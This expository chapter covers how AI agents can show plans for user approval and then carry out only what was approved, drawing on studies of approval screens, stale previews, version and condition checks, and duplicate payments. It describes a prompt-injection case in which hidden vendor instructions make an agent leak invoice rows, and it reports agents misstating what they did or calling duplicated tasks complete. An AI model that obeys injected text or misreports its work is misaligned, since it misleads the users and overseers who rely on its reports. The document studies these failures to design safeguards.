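Giving the ranker more candidates can make its choice worse. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents bought meals and services for simulated customers. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer. A builder who generates 50 plans should check that the ranker can still find the good ones.

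### A bias towards buying

A ranker may also favour plans that end in a purchase. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, tested how well models could predict a customer's next action from their previous ones, using 31,865 real Amazon shopping sessions. The customers bought something in 4,432 sessions (14%) and left without buying in the rest.

Models given only instructions, with no training on shopping records, bought more often than the customers did. They often kept shopping or made a purchase when the customer had closed the window. They also tended to stick with their first search, while people searched an average of 2.8 times per session. The best of these models predicted a customer's exact next action only 11.9% of the time. A much smaller model trained on customers' records did so 17.3% of the time, and the training brought its mix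 of actions closer to theirs.

Lu and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from benchmarks that reward agents for completing purchases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they worked from simplified page code without the product pictures that customers saw. They were imitating shoppers rather than preparing shortlists for them. But a ranker could have the same bias. When a request does not clearly ask for a purchase, as with Fowler's, at least one plan on the shortlist should therefore end without buying anything, for example by returning a price comparison.

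Even without this bias, a ranker may prefer conventional choices. In *The Basic B*** Effect*, the choices AI agents made for people were less distinctive and less varied than the ones people made for themselves. Such a preference would hurt users with unusual tastes most, because the ranker would be most likely to drop the plan that suits them.

### Whether seeing simulations changes people's choices

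*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) comes closest to testing how people choose between simulated alternatives. The system takes a recorded session between a programmer and a coding agent and replays it with other agents. Because the new agents may act differently, a model plays the programmer, using the goals and objections found in the recording.

Sixteen people who used coding agents supplied their own sessions. They first predicted how three agents would rank, then read the replays side by side without knowing which agent was which, and ranked them again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. The most common lesson, reported by 12 participants, was that a smaller and cheaper model had been good enough. Some preferences had little to do with whether the code worked. One participant preferred an agent that listened to one that kept proposing its own ideas,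 and a ranker based on task success would have missed that difference.

Participants said that 49% of the simulated replies in the replays sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. The study found that the new rankings were different but did not establish that they were better. Participants were ranking agents for future use, so a bad choice had no immediate consequences.

No study has tested how people choose among simulated plans when the agent will carry out the one they pick, so it is unknown whether a shortlist helps users catch more mistakes than a single preview. A shortlist could lead users to catch fewer mistakes if they pick the least bad of three wrong plans when they would have rejected each one on its own.

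## Showing a plan so that the user can judge it

A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and email the outside auditor "summary totals only". While working, the agent reads hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. If the user approves, the auditor receives the invoice rows that the user had said not to send.

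*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain a weakness of confirmation prompts. It distinguishes *local* violations, which are visible in the request itself, such as an email to a forbidden address, from *cumulative* violations, which a user can recognise only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A prompt that describes the next action can reveal only local violations. A list of everything the agent did contains the evidence for both kinds, but the user has to work out which of a dozen steps matter.

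Simulating the plan doesn't solve this if the preview shows only the final state of the simulation. A preview of just the finished email would show the auditor's address and an attachment called report.csv, and the user would learn no more than from an ordinary prompt.

### Four design rules

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, around four rules:

1. *Restate what the user asked for.* The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the user doesn't have to judge the request from memory.
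2. *Show the exact action.* The screen names the actual tool, file and recipient, not the agent's paraphrase of them. If any of these change after the review, the system has to check again.
3. *Combine the steps into one consequence.* A statement above the buttons connects the pending action to the earlier steps that matter. In the invoice example, the user reads that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that it would go to the auditor.
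4. *Make every claim checkable.* The user can open the recorded events behind the statement, and any gap in the evidence appears as a gap.

The statement describes the effect without calling it a violation. The user makes that judgement by comparing the statement with the quoted restriction.

### Testing the ledger on 80 people

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. The conventional prompt briefly described the action. The second interface added the exact details of the tool call. The chronological log also included the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done. The ledger contained the same facts as the log, reorganised according to the four rules.

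Each person decided on 12 requests involving email, cloud documents or purchasing, which makes 960 decisions in total. Six of the 12 requests broke the user's instructions.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
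| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The unsafe approval rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the ledger. After statistical adjustment, the second reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Organising the facts may therefore have helped a lot or not at all. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, so there is little reason to prefer the log.

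The ledger seemed most useful for long tasks. In 12-step workflows, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a small diagram showing which file came from which might work better.

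The ledger also has drawbacks, and they grow when most plans are good. If 5% of plans are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment, users reviewing 1,000 plans would approve about 15 fewer unsafe ones with the ledger than with a conventional prompt. They would also refuse about 55 more good plans and spend roughly 4.7 more hours deciding. If a mistaken refusal costs $5, as in the earlier example, and an hour of the user's time is worth $20, the extra cost is about $370. The ledger is worthwhile if an unsafe approval does more than about $24 of damage on average.

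That estimate is probably too favourable, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe and approval fatigue is more likely when bad plans are rare.

### Why the facts should come from recorded events

The ledger depends on separate software that records each tool call with its details and effects, and never uses the agent's description of its work. To connect the steps, the software tracks where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file *z* after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file inherits the origins *L* of all of them:

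*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

This is cautious, since an input may have contributed nothing to the new file. It ensures that report.csv stays linked to the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent names the file.

Before each consequential action, the software compares the combined effect of the agent's actions with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown". In a separate test without human reviewers, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the records, the share of cumulative violations it flagged fell from 86% to 64%. If the software misses a violation, the screen looks fine to the user. The people in the 80-person study saw only correct statements, so it is unknown how often they would have caught a wrong one.

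Alternatively, the agent can describe what it did, which is easier to build but less reliable. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, found 679 reports (10.3%) of agents misstating which actions they had performed. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after claiming to have updated it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found.

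Those reports describe finished work, but a preview is also a report, because it describes what happened in the sandbox. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates an agent's plan and report, which the agent writes, from the log of tool calls it executed. A builder should take the preview's prices, recipients and file changes from the log. The log doesn't contain the agent's assumptions and predictions, so the agent still has to supply them, and the preview should label them as the agent's.

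### Written plans that look right

A well-written plan can win approval even when it is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and an agent that worked in a simulated environment on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan.

About half the participants could edit the agent's written plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. About half could supervise the plan's execution by approving each action, giving feedback or specifying a different action. Some participants could do both, and some could do neither.

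Three of the six plans had a flaw. In the currency task, the user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it left out one of the exchanges.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Only 3% to 27% judged correctly on tasks with flawed plans, depending on the task and group, compared with 75% to 97% on tasks with good plans. People mostly trusted whatever plan they saw, and being able to edit it did not make their trust more accurate. He et al. suggest that the clear, logical layout made the flawed plans convincing.

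Editing the plan had mixed effects. It raised the success rate in the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But in an alarm-setting task where the plan was already correct, it lowered the rate from about 92% to about 79%, because some people made the plan worse. Supervising the execution helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It raised the success rate there from about 5% to about 22%. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results, and both made the work more demanding.

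The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so the success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The finding about trust may remain true for longer, since newer models write plans that look at least as convincing.

In 235 of the 717 cases where the written plan was fully correct (33%), the agent still made a mistake when carrying it out. Nobody could have found those mistakes by reading the plan. He et al. suggest that the agent could first run the plan in a simulation, so that people can check the outcome and decide whether to step in. One participant proposed a similar cycle of planning, testing and observing.

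### Faster checking, false confidence

Showing what the agent did, as well as what it planned, creates other difficulties. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied them in three experiments with 12 people each. The experiments used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which a web agent displays its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits.

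In the first experiment, people supervised three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed. In another task, the agent reported adding three items to a food order, and the user believed it, although the cart contained two.

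The second experiment compared three summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart emphasises process the most.

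For the third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full record of the agent's actions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark if the answer was unknown.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
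| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display had no meaningful effect on accuracy, but people who were wrong felt more confident. With only 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain, including the time saved.

The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The screen showed a green tick whenever the agent claimed to have met a requirement, even if the claim was wrong. A builder can avoid this by showing a tick only when software has checked that a recorded value meets the user's limit, which is easy for a maximum price but impossible for "a nice hotel".

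Participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and they wanted to know whether information was missing or contradicted the request. Some also wanted to give the agent an alternative when it asked for approval, instead of just accepting or rejecting.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly found that its 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A preview should therefore show users the decisive evidence instead of relying on them to look for it.

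### What people miss while watching an agent

People who follow an agent's steps tend to overlook everything else on the screen. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* with *dark patterns*, deceptive designs such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden charges that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make. Each of 22 people completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of the agent Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, let it play to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

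Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show that avoidance rose in ten, stayed the same in four and fell in two. The biggest improvement was for pre-ticked boxes, which 33% of people avoided when working alone and 80% when overseeing Operator. For websites that falsely implied the user had to register, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. Each figure is based on only about 11 people. Operator was also the most cautious of the six agents the researchers had tested, so its caution may explain some of the improvement.

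People often avoided a trick without recognising it, because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. One participant said that after the agent clicked on a product, "I did not even see other ones."

The display also divided people's attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, which it showed side by side. Eight people said they switched back and forth and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

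Simulation can avoid some of this, since the user can read the preview after the run finishes. But a summary of one plan could still narrow the user's attention to that plan. Tang and colleagues recommend showing which parts of a page the agent read, which options it considered and which warning signs it found. For a purchase, the preview should list anything the website had pre-selected and what the agent did about it. One participant asked to see the "top 3 choices" and decide between them, which is close to the shortlist described earlier.

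### Showing what could go wrong later

Some consequences of a plan appear only after the task is finished. *Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding a sun to a digital landscape. Painting it on the background looks the same as painting it on a separate layer until the user tries to move the sun.

Foresee guides users through tasks by overlaying instructions on their view in an augmented-reality headset. It uses generated pictures and videos to show how to do each step and what would happen if the user did it differently. Sun and colleagues tested it on 24 people who painted, played a survival game and mixed cocktails. Each person did one task with basic guidance, one with added video and one with the full system.

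With all three tasks combined, the differences between the versions were not statistically significant. In the painting task, people completed 83% of the steps without a recorded error with the full system, 63% with video and 47% with basic guidance. Only the difference between the full system and basic guidance was significant. People also answered 75% of quiz questions correctly with the full system and 54% with video, but that difference was not significant after a stricter statistical correction. Eight people used each version, and the analysis was exploratory.

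The participants were doing the tasks themselves, so the study doesn't show whether such previews help people approve an agent's plan. In a pilot study with six people, only one of the first four opened the optional controls for exploring mistakes, and only once. The designers then put the consequence permanently on the screen, and the last two people both reported checking it before they acted.

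Showing consequences did not always help users. One participant in the main study saw the picture of a mistake but didn't understand how it related to their own problem. Sun and colleagues recommend tying each consequence to the user's current choice and labelling it as hypothetical, so that users don't mistake it for an error that has already happened.

Refundable and non-refundable plane tickets buy the same seat and differ only if the user cancels. Instead of just labeling a ticket "non-refundable," a plan can state the consequence: "If you cancel, you lose $240."

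### Asking the user to show understanding

None of these displays ensures that the user understands the plan before approving it. In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggested that future AI systems should have a built-in limit, which he called a "leash", that makes them ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "Okay", and the AI might have to teach them the background and quiz them on it.

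Schulman's main concern was that AI-run companies could eventually outpace human decision-making, but he thought the idea could already help with security, for example when an assistant is about to spend money or hand over a password. He called the proposal preliminary and flawed. It would slow things down, which would create pressure to drop it. He was more concerned that regulators might use such limits to stop AI systems from doing work they should be allowed to do.

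He presented no experiment, but the ledger study suggests that a quiz would often reveal misunderstandings. Even people who used the ledger got 18% of the comprehension questions wrong.

We can use the asking rule to estimate when a quiz would be worth the user's time. Suppose one question takes 30 seconds, which costs about 17 cents at $20 an hour, and raises the user's chance of catching a wrong plan from 0.76 to 0.80. If 5% of plans are wrong and the question causes no extra refusals, it is worth asking when the potential loss exceeds about $83. That would justify a question before a $400 flight but not before a grocery order. The size of the improvement is invented. Users would also probably learn to click through a question that was always the same.

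A useful question tests whether the user understands the consequence they are most likely to have missed. An example is "How much do you get back if you cancel?" A question like "Have you read the terms?" is less useful because the user can just say yes.

### A sample preview

The preview below shows the first plan from the Boston-to-Chicago shortlist, the non-refundable Thursday evening flight. It adds some invented details and marks where each line comes from.

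| Line | What the user sees | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Your request | "Get me home to Chicago for Friday, under $350." | Your words |
| If you approve | The agent buys one ticket and charges $240 to your card. If you cancel, you lose the $240. | Observed on the airline's payment page, Monday 12:05 |
| Flight | Leaves Boston on Thursday at 18:00, arrives in Chicago at 19:50 | Observed on the same page |
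| Your limit | $110 below $350 | Calculated from the observed price |
| Extras | The website had pre-selected insurance for $22. The agent removed it. | Observed in the simulation |
| What "for Friday" means | You want to wake up in Chicago on Friday. Another plan arrives on Friday morning. | Assumed by the agent |
| Getting home | You reach your front door at about 21:00 if the flight is on time. | Predicted |
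| Checked bag | The agent could not find the price. | Unknown |
| Payment | Your bank may decline the charge. | Unknown until purchase |
| Your choices | "Buy this ticket for $240", "Change something", "None of these" | |

The "if you approve" line is the combined consequence from the ledger's third rule. It directly follows the user's own words so the user can compare the two. Each observed line should link to the screenshot or recorded event behind it. The time lets the user see how old the fare is.

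Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from Amazon Web Services, likewise recommends that an approval dialog describe the change and its possible consequences, identify what it affects and state whether the user can reverse it. It also advises labeling a button with its action, so the button here reads "Buy this ticket for $240" instead of "OK". Pochampally and colleagues add that an agent should visually separate "here is my analysis" from "I am now executing this action". In a chat window, the preview should therefore look different from the messages in which the agent compares flights.

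The assumption has its own line because it is the most likely reason for a user to refuse an otherwise good plan. If the assumption is wrong, the user can correct it with "Change something" instead of starting again.

The preview should list an unknown only if it could change the user's decision. An unknown checked-bag fee belongs in the preview because it might make another airline cheaper, although the agent should first try to find the fee. A warning that the airline might go bankrupt would only make the useful lines harder to notice.

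A shortlist of three plans in this format would have about 30 lines. The agent can shorten it by showing the request once and placing the plans side by side, with the day, price and refund terms at the top. It can put details such as the flight number behind a link, but anything that might lead the user to refuse should stay in the main view, because people in the Foresee pilot rarely opened optional panels.

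## Carrying out the approved plan and nothing else

A user asks an agent for a refundable train ticket to Boston on Friday, for no more than $90. At noon the agent simulates the purchase up to the payment page and finds a seat on the 16:00 train for $84. The user approves this preview at 13:00. By then the fare may have gone up, the train may have sold out, or only non-refundable tickets may be left. A preview that no longer matches current conditions is called a *stale preview*.

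Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program then acts as if it still held. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) found that this could happen in 56 of 66 agent tasks involving banking, travel, email and workplace chat. In one part of the tests, the average gap between the check and the action was 1.7 seconds. If a user takes an hour to approve a plan, the gap is about 2,000 times as long.

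Files and permissions can also change while the user is deciding. A colleague may edit the document the agent is about to change, or an administrator may withdraw the agent's access to a folder.

### The execution procedure

1. *Record exactly what the user approved.* For the ticket, this means the railway, train, date, passenger, number of seats, refund terms, payment card and highest acceptable price, plus a time when the approval expires.
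2. *Check that the conditions still hold.* Just before paying, software reads the current payment page and compares it with the record.
3. *Commit once.* Software submits the recorded order and marks the approval as used, so that it cannot authorise a second purchase.
4. *Verify the result.* Software compares the railway's confirmation with the record.
5. *Stop if anything fails.* The agent shows the user what changed and asks for a new approval.

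The approval record has to identify exactly what the reviewer approved. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't do this, as Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits*. Their design stores a fingerprint of the exact item together with the evidence the reviewer saw. Only a separate program holds the password for the action, and it refuses to act unless the pending action matches the record. If the agent held the password, it could skip the check. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing records from past workflows, which showed that it is feasible but not how well it works in a live product.

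Some existing tools cover part of the procedure. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, rejects a resumed run if its arguments differ from the approved ones, according to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). But identical arguments can still be out of date. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that two other toolkits, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, run approved calls without rechecking the approval or the state of the outside world. Builders who use them need to add these checks themselves.

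The check should come as close to the action as possible. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, built such a check for agents that use a browser. Their software records changes to the page while the agent decides what to do, then cancels the agent's click just before it happens if any of those changes could matter. They tried it on 14 cases, some with prices that changed before the agent confirmed a purchase. Without the check, the agent acted on an outdated page in all 14 cases. With the check, it never did so in ten runs of each case. A written warning to watch for page changes made no measurable difference.

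The check took less than 0.05 seconds, but there was still a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click. Only the website could close that gap completely. It would have to accept an instruction such as "sell this ticket if it costs at most $90" and do the check and the sale as one operation. Databases can do this, but ordinary checkout pages don't offer it.

Jiang and colleagues also found that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, could stop the agent. Frequent such stops would add to approval fatigue.

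### Blocking every change or only the relevant ones

A *version check* blocks the action if anything in the record has changed. Many databases give each record a version number that goes up with every edit, so the check only has to compare two numbers. A *condition check* tests only the facts that make the action acceptable.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. While the agent waits for approval, the customer's display name might change, the limit might fall to £90 or to £50, or a colleague might pay the refund first. A version check would stop the refund in all four cases. A condition check would stop it only if the limit had fallen to £50 or a colleague had already paid.

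Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using pairs of harmless and harmful changes. In one pair, a copy of some data has passed validation, and an agent is about to make it the official copy. The harmful change sets the validation result to "failed", while the harmless change increases an audit counter. Both move the record from version 17 to version 18. They built similar tests for 16 operations, including restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access rights, and ran them on a real database. They timed each change to do the most damage.

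The table's middle columns show the share of the 1,600 harmless changes that each check blocked and the share of all 3,520 decisions that ended in an unsafe change to the database.

| Check | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe results | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Any change anywhere in the system | 100% | 0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version check on the record | 80% | 0% | 0.10 ms |
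| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

All three checks prevented every unsafe result, but only the condition check did so without blocking safe actions. All three were fast enough that speed is no reason to choose one over another.

These checks ran in the same database operation as the change. When the software instead read the record, checked it and then wrote the change separately, 45.5% of the results were unsafe, the same as with no check. That is a worst case, because the researchers placed the other change between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of the results were unsafe.

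The condition check includes only the conditions its builder thought of, which is a serious weakness. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that the conditions did not cover, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The condition check let all five through in every trial. The version check stopped three but missed the other two because those changes were in a different part of the database.

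A builder can combine the approaches for a purchase by having the software apply conditions to the parts of the order it recognises and block anything new. The software would then allow a fare change within the limit but block an unexpected "travel insurance" charge, even if the total is still under $90.

The software should keep the version number itself. In the same study, 4.9% of the results were unsafe when the check relied on the number that the model wrote into its request, because models sometimes wrote the wrong one. None were unsafe when the check used the number that the software had recorded.

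Second, a blocked agent should be told why. When agents received only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried the same action after 48.2% of blocks, although no retry was safe. When the message named the failed condition and its current value, they retried after 1.6%. The check would have stopped these retries too, but each one wastes time. The models in this test were small, and stronger ones may need less explanation.

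### An $84 approval with a $90 limit

The table applies both checks to the train ticket, treating any change to the payment page as a new version.

| What the payment page shows at one o'clock | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|
| $84, with a different advertisement | Stop | Buy |
| $88 | Stop | Buy |
| $97 | Stop | Stop |
| $84, but non-refundable | Stop | Stop |
| $89, including $5 for a seat reservation nobody asked for | Stop | Stop if new charges need approval |

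The agent can go ahead at $88 only if the user approved a range that includes it. If the button was labeled "Buy for $84", the user agreed to pay only $84, even though they mentioned $90 in the original request. A better label is "Buy for $84, or up to $90 if the fare changes". The agent should then report that it paid $88.

The approval no longer applies at $97. The agent should say that the fare has risen from $84 to $97, which is $7 over the limit, and ask whether to buy at the new price, look for another train or buy nothing. If the user accepts the new price, the software makes a new record with it. The agent must not raise the limit itself, even if $97 is the cheapest fare left.

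A purchase can also stay within the price limit when the user's reason for choosing it no longer holds. Suppose the shortlist included a 14:00 train for $86, and the user picked the 16:00 because it was $2 cheaper. If the 16:00 then rises to $88, it is $2 more expensive, but the purchase still passes every check. A $2 difference hardly matters, but for a larger purchase the record could include the condition that the chosen plan is still cheaper than the runner-up.

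### Cheap checks on commands and file edits

Althoubi's command verifier from *Look Before You Leap* catches actions that can no longer work as written. It checks, without calling a model, that a command's syntax is valid, that the program exists, and that the program's help text lists the options used.

The first two checks caught half of the 7,944 invalid commands in the test and did not reject any of the 1,986 valid ones. The third check raised the catch rate to the 95.8% reported earlier, but it also rejected 10% of the valid commands, because help texts are incomplete. Skipping one ambiguous kind of option reduced this to 7% without missing any more errors. Althoubi therefore suggests that the first two checks should block a command and the third should only warn. The three checks together usually take about 2.6 milliseconds.

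File edits can silently corrupt a file when line numbers shift, so it is safer to identify the target by its content. An edit that quotes the text to be replaced can fail safely when that text is gone, so the quotation also serves as a condition check. Althoubi's version also makes no change when several passages match about equally well. It put one edit in the wrong place in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a looser method that put 2.3% in the wrong place.

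The errors in these tests were artificial, so the rates for real agents may differ.

### Preventing a second payment after a timeout

Suppose the agent submits the $88 order and the connection times out. The railway may never have received the order, may still be processing it, or may have charged the card but failed to deliver its reply. The user could pay twice if the agent tries again, or may have no ticket if it gives up.

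A *request key*, also called an idempotency key, solves this when the service supports it:

1. Before the first attempt, the software creates a unique key for the order.
2. It sends the key along with the order, and the service stores the key with the result.
3. After a timeout, the software sends the same order with the same key.
4. If the service has already seen the key, it returns the first result without charging again. Otherwise it processes the order normally.

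Looking for an existing order before retrying, which seems simpler, fails if the first request is still in progress. The agent finds nothing and orders again, and both orders go through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often this happens in simulated services for billing, email and other tasks. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, six leading models repeated it in 0.5% of cases, because they usually looked first. When the first request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56%.

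Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across the faults tested when agents could attach a key to every action that needed one. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key in 432 cases, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second.

Waiting before looking helps less than using keys. With delays of up to two hours, agents that waited an hour completed the task without a duplicate 84% of the time, compared with 92% for agents that had keys, which finished in about a minute. After causing a duplicate, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of cases, so those reports would not have alerted the user.

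Software should choose the key and attach it, because some models mix keys up. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 trials when the prompt showed only that key, but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt also listed an invalid one as a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no such mistakes.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the idempotency key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and a time window. A late retry could fall into the next window, get a new key and run the action twice. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead derive the key from the approval record, so each approval has one key however late the retry comes.

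Keys also expire on the service's side. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), for example, a service returns the stored result for 24 hours by default. After that, Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only with proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later.

An ordinary checkout page usually doesn't let the agent supply a key. After a timeout, the agent should look for the order in the user's account and email. If it finds nothing, it should not click again, and it should tell the user that the outcome is unknown. In Li's tests, the leading models caused fewer duplicates when they could not look up the result (13%) than when they could (28% to 31%), because without a lookup they mostly asked a person.

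### Comparing the result with the approval

A service can report success and still have done something the user didn't approve. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an application that lets an agent mark an invoice as paid. A database rule automatically creates a notification whenever this happens. The agent's request succeeds and the invoice reads "paid", but checking only the invoice would miss the notification.

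The EffectMatch system makes the change provisionally, lists everything that changed, and compares the list with what the application approved. Here it would undo both changes. If it can't determine everything that changed, it treats the result as uncertain and doesn't let later steps rely on it.

On 12 business tasks, EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 wrong ones, which included missing, duplicated and altered changes. A simpler safeguard that undid the work whenever a tool reported an error accepted all 117 wrong results. In a separate timing test, EffectMatch's comparison typically added about one millisecond per task.

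With an outside service such as the railway, software can compare the result with the approved plan only after the agent has acted. It should check that there is one refundable ticket for the right train and that the charge is $88. If the confirmation shows two tickets, the agent should stop before it emails the itinerary.

### Holding a whole task until one commit point

*Cordon* targets cumulative violations like the one in the auditor example, where each step looks acceptable but the combination does not. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a service outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues that may include the key.

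Cordon handles this by delaying every lasting effect until the end of the task. File changes go into a separate copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Messages and other outside actions go into an outbox. Like the Cumulative Consent Ledger, Cordon tracks where each result came from, so it can trace the message back to the logs. At the commit point, it checks all of this together, then either applies the file changes and releases the outbox or discards everything.

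The developers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, such as ones that leaked secrets or deleted many files. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Safeguards modelled on existing products stopped 14 and detected another five too late. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the developers built the workflows themselves, around the kinds of risk that Cordon can detect, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle other risks.

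Undoing the file changes took about four milliseconds and left nothing behind, while two common ways of restoring files with the version-control program Git typically left 73 differences. Approving every risky workflow raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Cordon protects only actions that go through tools it controls, and it can't take back a message after releasing it. The longer an order waits in the outbox, the more likely its price is to be out of date, so the condition checks should run again when the outbox opens.

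### Why compensation is not reversal

Suppose the plan also includes a hotel room in Boston. Software can submit both bookings at the same moment, but the railway and the hotel are separate companies. One may accept while the other refuses, which could leave the user with a train ticket but no room.

The usual remedy is *compensation*, a second action that offsets the first, such as cancelling the ticket. This leaves the user close to where they started, but not exactly there. The refund may take days, the railway may keep a fee, and the seat may cost more if the user wants it back. If the agent emailed the wrong person, compensation may only be an apology. Li therefore counts a double charge as a failure even if the agent later refunds it.

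Putting the steps in the right order can reduce the need for costly compensation. If the hotel allows free cancellation and the train ticket is non-refundable, the agent should book the hotel first. If the train is then full, it can cancel the room for free. In the opposite order, a full hotel would leave the user with a ticket they can't return.

Compensation also needs the user's approval. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a new action with its own effects, and the user may not want it. Someone whose hotel is full might prefer to keep the train ticket and stay with a friend. The agent can ask when the problem occurs, or the original preview can include a line such as "If the hotel is full, cancel the train ticket and lose the $10 fee", so that the user decides before the agent makes either booking.

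## A purchase from request to payment

An online purchase uses every step described so far, but most of the work before payment happens on the shops' real websites, and very little of it is simulated. The example order below, including the brand of coffee pods, is invented.

On Monday morning a user writes, "Get my sister a pod coffee machine for her birthday on Saturday. $120 at most with delivery. She uses Brio pods." The agent turns this into limits that software can check: one machine that takes Brio pods, delivery to the sister's address by Friday, and a total of at most $120. Brio sells small and large pods, and no machine takes both. Most machines take small pods, so the agent assumes the sister uses those and records the assumption.

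### Three carts, one payment

The agent visits three shops without logging in. It puts a machine in each cart, enters the sister's ZIP code to get a delivery price, and stops before "Place order".

| | Shop A | Shop B | Shop C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | $79 | $98 | $104 |
| Delivery | Free | $9 | $12 |
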